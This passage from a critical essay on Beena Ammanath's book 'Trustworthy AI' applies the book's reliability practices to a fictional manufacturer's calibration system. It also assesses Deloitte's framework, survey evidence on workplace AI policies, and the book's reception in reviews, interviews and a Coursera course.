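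Suppose, again with invented figures, that BAM's calibration system produces a bad part 2% of the time on both its training data and its test data. The rate stays at 2% in Germany and North America but is 9% in Vietnam. The practices in the extract would catch this at different points, and some might miss it.

A data audit comes first. Ammanath borrows three questions from the US Government Accountability Office: whether the data measure the right things, whether they are complete, and whether they reflect the real world. An audit at BAM could have shown that none of the records came from Vietnam. She suggests involving IT leaders, legal experts and ethicists, but the most useful person at BAM would be an engineer who had worked in one of the Vietnamese plants.

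Benchmarks are standards that the company chooses while it is still training the model. One benchmark Ammanath suggests is human performance. If staff in Vietnam used to calibrate the machines themselves and 3% of the parts were bad, 9% is a clear failure, and BAM would have known before launch what figure to look for.

Ammanath also recommends tools that report a model's uncertainty about each output. In Vietnam, high uncertainty could prompt a technician to check the machine's settings. But Ammanath herself notes that models sometimes classify unfamiliar inputs with high confidence, as the delivery robot did with the railway tracks. The tools might therefore fail to warn the technician about an unfamiliar input.

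To detect drift, operators compare the live system's inputs and outputs with those in a reference set, and the result depends heavily on which set they choose. If BAM used the original training data, the Vietnamese readings would look unusual from the first day. If it used each plant's first month of operation, the comparison would show nothing wrong, because the Vietnamese plants had been different from the start. If humidity was the cause and the plants had no humidity sensor, it might not show up in either comparison.

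The extract mentions another mathematical technique, the Lipschitz-constrained model, which guarantees that a small change in the input produces only a small change in the output. In symbols, |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|, where x and y are two inputs, f gives the model's output, and L is a fixed limit. This protects the system against tiny disturbances. It would not help Mariam much if the air in Vietnam is very different from the air in Germany, because the guarantee then allows a large change in the settings and doesn't ensure that the change is correct.

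Repeated testing after launch is the simplest practice and perhaps the most useful to her. An inspector who measured 100 finished parts a day in Vietnam would find about nine bad ones instead of two. BAM would have to test each plant separately, because if Vietnam makes 10% of its parts, the error rate for the whole company is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 9% = 2.7%, and an alarm set at 3% would not go off. Ammanath makes the general point that a model that performs well on average can still occasionally produce outputs with serious consequences.

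The earlier stages need attention even if inspection would have caught the fault anyway. The audit would have caught it before BAM shipped any bad parts. Later checks also depend on earlier decisions, since nobody can monitor humidity without a sensor or compare live data with training data that the company has thrown away. Inspections are still needed after the audit because a local supplier may change its steel two years after launch.

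All this costs money, and Ammanath asks for more effort on some systems than on others. A program that plays chess needs little monitoring because the rules of chess stay the same, whereas a chatbot has to cope with changing slang and bad grammar. She suggests that a company might run daily checks on high-risk models that it updates often, with a person verifying the outputs, and check less important models less often, sometimes automatically.

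### Chapter 11's method, and whether it works

In the chapter *Trustworthy AI in Practice*, Ammanath promises a method in "three broad steps", but the headings number only two. The first is to identify the relevant dimensions of trust, and the second is to cultivate trust through people, processes and technologies. The third may be the next section, "Guidelines for Action on Trustworthy AI".

*Trustworthy AI in practice*, an article on Deloitte's website with the same title as the chapter, explains what the firm means by people, processes and technologies. The company defines who has a say over each system and trains those people. It looks for risks, then for gaps in its controls, and checks that models perform as expected. It uses software to monitor the models once they are running.

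At BAM, reliability would matter most for the grinding machines, followed closely by safety, while fairness would hardly be relevant. A named engineer in each plant would have the authority to switch the system off. Each plant would start using the system only after a sample of its own parts had passed inspection, and a drift monitor would run afterwards.

The first step is the riskier one, because a team can leave out a dimension it has never thought about. Juan's data scientists would have been satisfied with choosing performance alone. The method therefore depends on who takes part, and Deloitte's article is right to give plant floor operators a role.

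Deloitte also has a good rule of thumb for how much oversight a system needs. If AI highlights key terms in a contract and an accountant still reads the whole contract, the company may not need to supervise the AI heavily. If AI authorises payments, the directors who oversee the accounts may need to understand exactly what it can approve and how management monitors it. Akmal's purchasing software only made recommendations, so it fell between these two cases.

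Deloitte calls these approaches "demonstrated tactics", but the article contains no results from any company that used them. The survey by Gillespie and colleagues has some relevant figures, and at first sight they are discouraging. Employees admitted to misusing AI, for example by putting sensitive company information into public tools, more often where the employer had rules about generative AI:

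| Employer's position on generative AI, according to the employee | Employees reporting such misuse |
|---|---|
| Bans it | 67% |
| Has a policy guiding its use | 56% |
| Employee does not know of any policy | 38% |
| Has no policy | 33% |

The results don't show that policies cause misuse. Some of the questions were about breaking company rules, which employees can't do if there are none. Employers may also be more likely to write a policy when their staff use AI heavily or have already misused it. The researchers conclude only that bans may be ineffective and that a policy doesn't guarantee compliance, which seems right.

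The encouraging evidence has the same weakness. Employees who saw more organisational support for AI and its responsible use also reported more benefits from AI at work, with a correlation of 0.56. But well-run companies probably have better training and software too, and employees who like their employer may rate it highly on everything.

Many companies do not yet have controls to test. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed employees whose organisations use AI. In advanced economies, only 52% said their organisation regularly monitors its AI systems, and 55% said somebody is accountable for overseeing them. In emerging economies, the figures were 71% and 72%. These are employees' impressions, and some companies may monitor systems without telling their staff.

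A framework doesn't guarantee reliable work, even at Deloitte. In 2025 Deloitte Australia partly refunded the Australian government for a report that contained AI-generated errors, including references to publications that do not exist. Deloitte had been advising clients to validate AI output for five years, but the report still needed a person to check its references before it went out. This is one failure in a very large firm, and it doesn't refute Ammanath's book, which gives companies the same advice.

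## How the book was received

*Trustworthy AI* got a friendly reception and very little independent scrutiny. Most coverage was promotion or interviews with Ammanath. One company that summarises business books rated it highly, and a few readers left ratings or short comments online. A general web search in December 2026 found no review in an academic journal, library periodical or newspaper, but many such reviews are behind paywalls, so one may exist.

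### Endorsements

Kay Firth-Butterfield's foreword seems to be the only endorsement from a named person. Neither Deloitte's launch announcement on PR Newswire nor the jacket text on a bookseller's page includes praise from readers. The phrase "a can't miss resource" comes from the jacket's sales copy. Deloitte also promises "groundbreaking case studies" in the announcement, which is a strange description because the nine main chapters all open at a fictional company.

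Firth-Butterfield was well qualified to judge the book. She is a barrister and former judge who became the world's first chief AI ethics officer in 2014, according to TU Wien's profile *Kay Firth-Butterfield*. But her employer at the time, the World Economic Forum, already had links with Deloitte and Ammanath. Deloitte describes itself as a long-standing strategic partner of the Forum, and the Forum's Japanese website has a November 2021 article by Ammanath on virtual assistants.

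The links became closer after the book came out. In January, Deloitte (2023) announced that it was a founding sponsor of the Forum's new Centre for Trustworthy Technology and would have a seat on the board. Firth-Butterfield has since served as the centre's executive director and Ammanath as a board member.

These later roles do little to explain why Firth-Butterfield wrote the foreword, and the earlier partnership is only a weak reason to doubt her sincerity. A better reason to be cautious about any foreword is that authors choose who writes it, unlike who reviews the book.

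### An independent rating

getAbstract, the summary company, gave the book 8 out of 10 and labelled it analytical and well structured, with concrete examples. Its reviewer found the writing accessible and said that every chapter offers strategies and methods of oversight.

getAbstract has no obvious tie to Ammanath or Deloitte, so its opinion counts for more than the foreword. But it sells summaries, and presumably picks books that it expects its subscribers to like. An 8 probably means that the book is good by the standards of business books that somebody already thought worth summarising.

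The rating also mostly reflects how clear and useful the book is, and much less whether its claims are true. The getAbstract summary repeats that AI "can do only as humans direct", although systems that meet their goals in unintended ways are evidence against this. It also compares AI today to the first cars, which drove on streets without traffic rules, although laws such as the GDPR already applied. This isn't a fault in the summary, which is supposed to report the author's views, but a reviewer in a law or computer science journal would probably have questioned both points.

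### What readers thought, and whether a layperson can follow the book

Few people have rated the book on booksellers' sites. On Audible's British site, the audiobook had one rating, of 4 out of 5 stars, in September 2024. Bookbot showed an average of 4.0 from four ratings in January 2026, and ThriftBooks had no ratings in February 2026. These averages mean very little because they come from so few ratings. One more rating of one star would lower Bookbot's average to 3.4.

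Audiobooks Now reproduces parts of three readers' comments from Goodreads. Josua, writing exactly a year after publication, enjoyed the book and highlighted its advice to empower people, amend processes and develop technology, which is the second step of the method in chapter 11. Zi listened to the audiobook, found it relevant, and thought about going through it again to understand it better.

Hanan, who wrote twelve days after publication, had more reservations. In Hanan's view, the book suits someone who knows AI "to an intermediate extent" and is "not for a layman clearly". But getAbstract thinks general business readers can follow it.

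Both could be right, because the book's difficulty varies. Readers don't need to know anything about AI to follow the chapter openings, in which Mariam wonders why customers are returning parts and Akmal gets an angry call about invoices. The extract on reliability is much harder. Ammanath discusses estimates of a model's uncertainty, the choice of a reference set for detecting drift, and Lipschitz-constrained models. A chief executive could skip the last of these and still learn that the company should keep testing its system after launch, but a reader who wanted to understand every sentence would need some help.

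getAbstract and Hanan may also have different readers in mind. getAbstract's general business reader has probably been through a few software projects and knows what return on investment is, while Hanan's layman may know little about either business or AI. Hanan objected to the detailed treatment of AI practice, but thought the structure, built around an imaginary organisation, was "pretty simple". Wiley seems to have judged the difficulty similarly, since it labels an online course that closely follows the book "intermediate".

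### Interviews and press coverage

Journalists and podcasters gave the book more attention than reviewers did, but they mostly let Ammanath explain it. INDIAai interviewed her around the launch, which included a question-and-answer session with her. The analyst George Anadiotis released an interview with her on his podcast, Orchestrate all the Things, the day after publication, and wrote an article for the technology site VentureBeat. These interviews are good evidence of what Ammanath thinks and of what hosts expected to interest their listeners, but poor evidence of whether she is right.

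Some of the introductions relied on the book's publicity. Anadiotis began by asking who would not want "a pragmatic and direct approach" to ethics and trust in AI, which is almost word for word what the back jacket offers. Hanselman (2022) recommended the book in a technology podcast episode, *Towards Trustworthy AI with Beena Ammanath*, as "an essential resource" for business, government and society at large. The publisher had used the same phrase, but for business leaders and organisations that use AI, not society at large.

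Towards Data Science's *117. Beena Ammanath* (2022), a 46-minute podcast episode, introduced trustworthy AI as a popular buzzword that is often vaguely defined. It asked who gets to define trustworthiness and who is responsible when a lack of it leads to harm. That November, in *Making "AI Ethics" Productive*, Faggella (2022) talked to Ammanath about practising AI ethics in ways that also serve a company's goals, a narrower and more comfortable subject for her.

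Kate Kaye, who interviewed Ammanath for the technology news site Protocol, asked the most probing questions. Ammanath writes in the book that AI ethics has received "relatively slight" attention. But Kaye began by observing that there was already plenty of guidance and lists of principles, and asked why Ammanath wanted to add to them. "I really didn't want to," Ammanath replied. She said people had kept drawing her into discussions of bias, and she thought the public was hearing only one side of the story. She had worked on predicting jet engine failures and the output of wind turbines, where reliability and safety matter more than fairness.

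That is a decent reason to write about more than bias, but it doesn't fully answer Kaye, because Deloitte's 2020 list already included reliability and security.

Ammanath also gave the example of cameras at traffic lights that use facial recognition to look for victims of human trafficking. She asked whether we would still want the system if it were biased but 60% better than people working by themselves. The answer depends on who benefits. Suppose officers without the system find 5 of 50 victims in each of two ethnic groups. A system that found 14 in the first group and 2 in the second would find 16 victims instead of 10, which is 60% more, but it would find fewer in the second group than the officers did. A city could avoid this by continuing the officers' own searches alongside the cameras, but only if somebody had checked the results for each group. The example deserved a follow-up question,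 but Kaye moved on to companies that use charitable projects to distract people from controversial ones.

Kaye pressed harder on Deloitte's own conduct. The firm had won a $106 million contract in 2020 to build the Pentagon's platform for developing AI, and she asked whether anyone on such projects considers what could go wrong. Ammanath said she doesn't do client work, but teams that do come to her for advice, and she thought she had a message in her mailbox about another government client. Kaye doubted that the advice reached the customer. "I know the conversation is happening," Ammanath answered, and said the team was offering scenarios of what could go wrong and could tell the client it would put guardrails in place.

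Kaye had asked about "the real impact", which a conversation alone does not show. Ammanath did not mention any project that Deloitte had changed or turned down. Confidentiality may have prevented her, especially with military work. But she writes that the responsible decision is sometimes not to release a system, and one example from Deloitte, even without the client's name, would have been more persuasive than anything that happens at BAM.

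Ammanath was more concrete about what a company can do internally. Deloitte was training all its employees in its ethical principles for AI, and she suggested that other companies add this to the integrity training they already give on an employee's first day. Project proposals usually have a section on return on investment, and she would add one on how the project could go wrong and whom it might leave behind. She thought even a marketing intern evaluating a recruiting tool should know what to ask, and whom to call if the answers are unsatisfactory. A company could adopt these steps in a week, faster than it could adopt a review covering nine dimensions.

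Some of the other coverage draws on Kaye's interview and could easily be mistaken for independent opinions of the book. Media Street, an Irish site, reposted the interview in full. The Consulting Report, a trade site, published an article that follows it closely but leaves out the Pentagon. The article praises the book as "an important part of starting those conversations now".

### Free copies, extracts and a course

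The magazine Future published an extract on reliability, and Chief Executive magazine published one on accountability. Chief Executive's readers are the people Deloitte most wanted to reach. Ascent Audio released the audiobook, which lasts almost six hours, on 24 May 2022.

To mark the first anniversary of publication, Deloitte offered free copies to libraries and community colleges in the United States. It called the book "best-selling" but gave no sales figures and named no bestseller list. The term has no fixed meaning, and sellers sometimes use it for a book that briefly led a narrow category on a retail site. The small number of ratings suggests modest sales to the public, but this is also weak evidence, because companies may buy a business book in bulk, and employees who get a copy at work have little reason to rate it on a bookseller's site. The giveaway also makes it harder to judge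 interest from library catalogues, since some libraries may hold copies they didn't choose to buy.

The clearest sign of later use is *Trust and Ethics in AI*, Wiley's course on Coursera. Wiley almost certainly based it on the book, although the course description mentions neither the book nor Ammanath and gives the instructor as "Wiley Skills Network". The course's twelve modules match the book's twelve chapters in subject and order. The first module presents AI as mathematical models that do not think. The safety module combines human values with objectives, as a section of Ammanath's safety chapter does. The accountability module covers "AI-driven procurement systems", an odd choice for a general course unless someone at Wiley had Akmal's purchasing software in mind.

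The course takes about eight hours and is mostly text, with 38 readings and 13 videos. The testimonials on its page praise Coursera in general, so they don't show what students thought of this course. Unless the readings credit Ammanath, students could finish the course without learning that its list of principles began as a consulting firm's framework.
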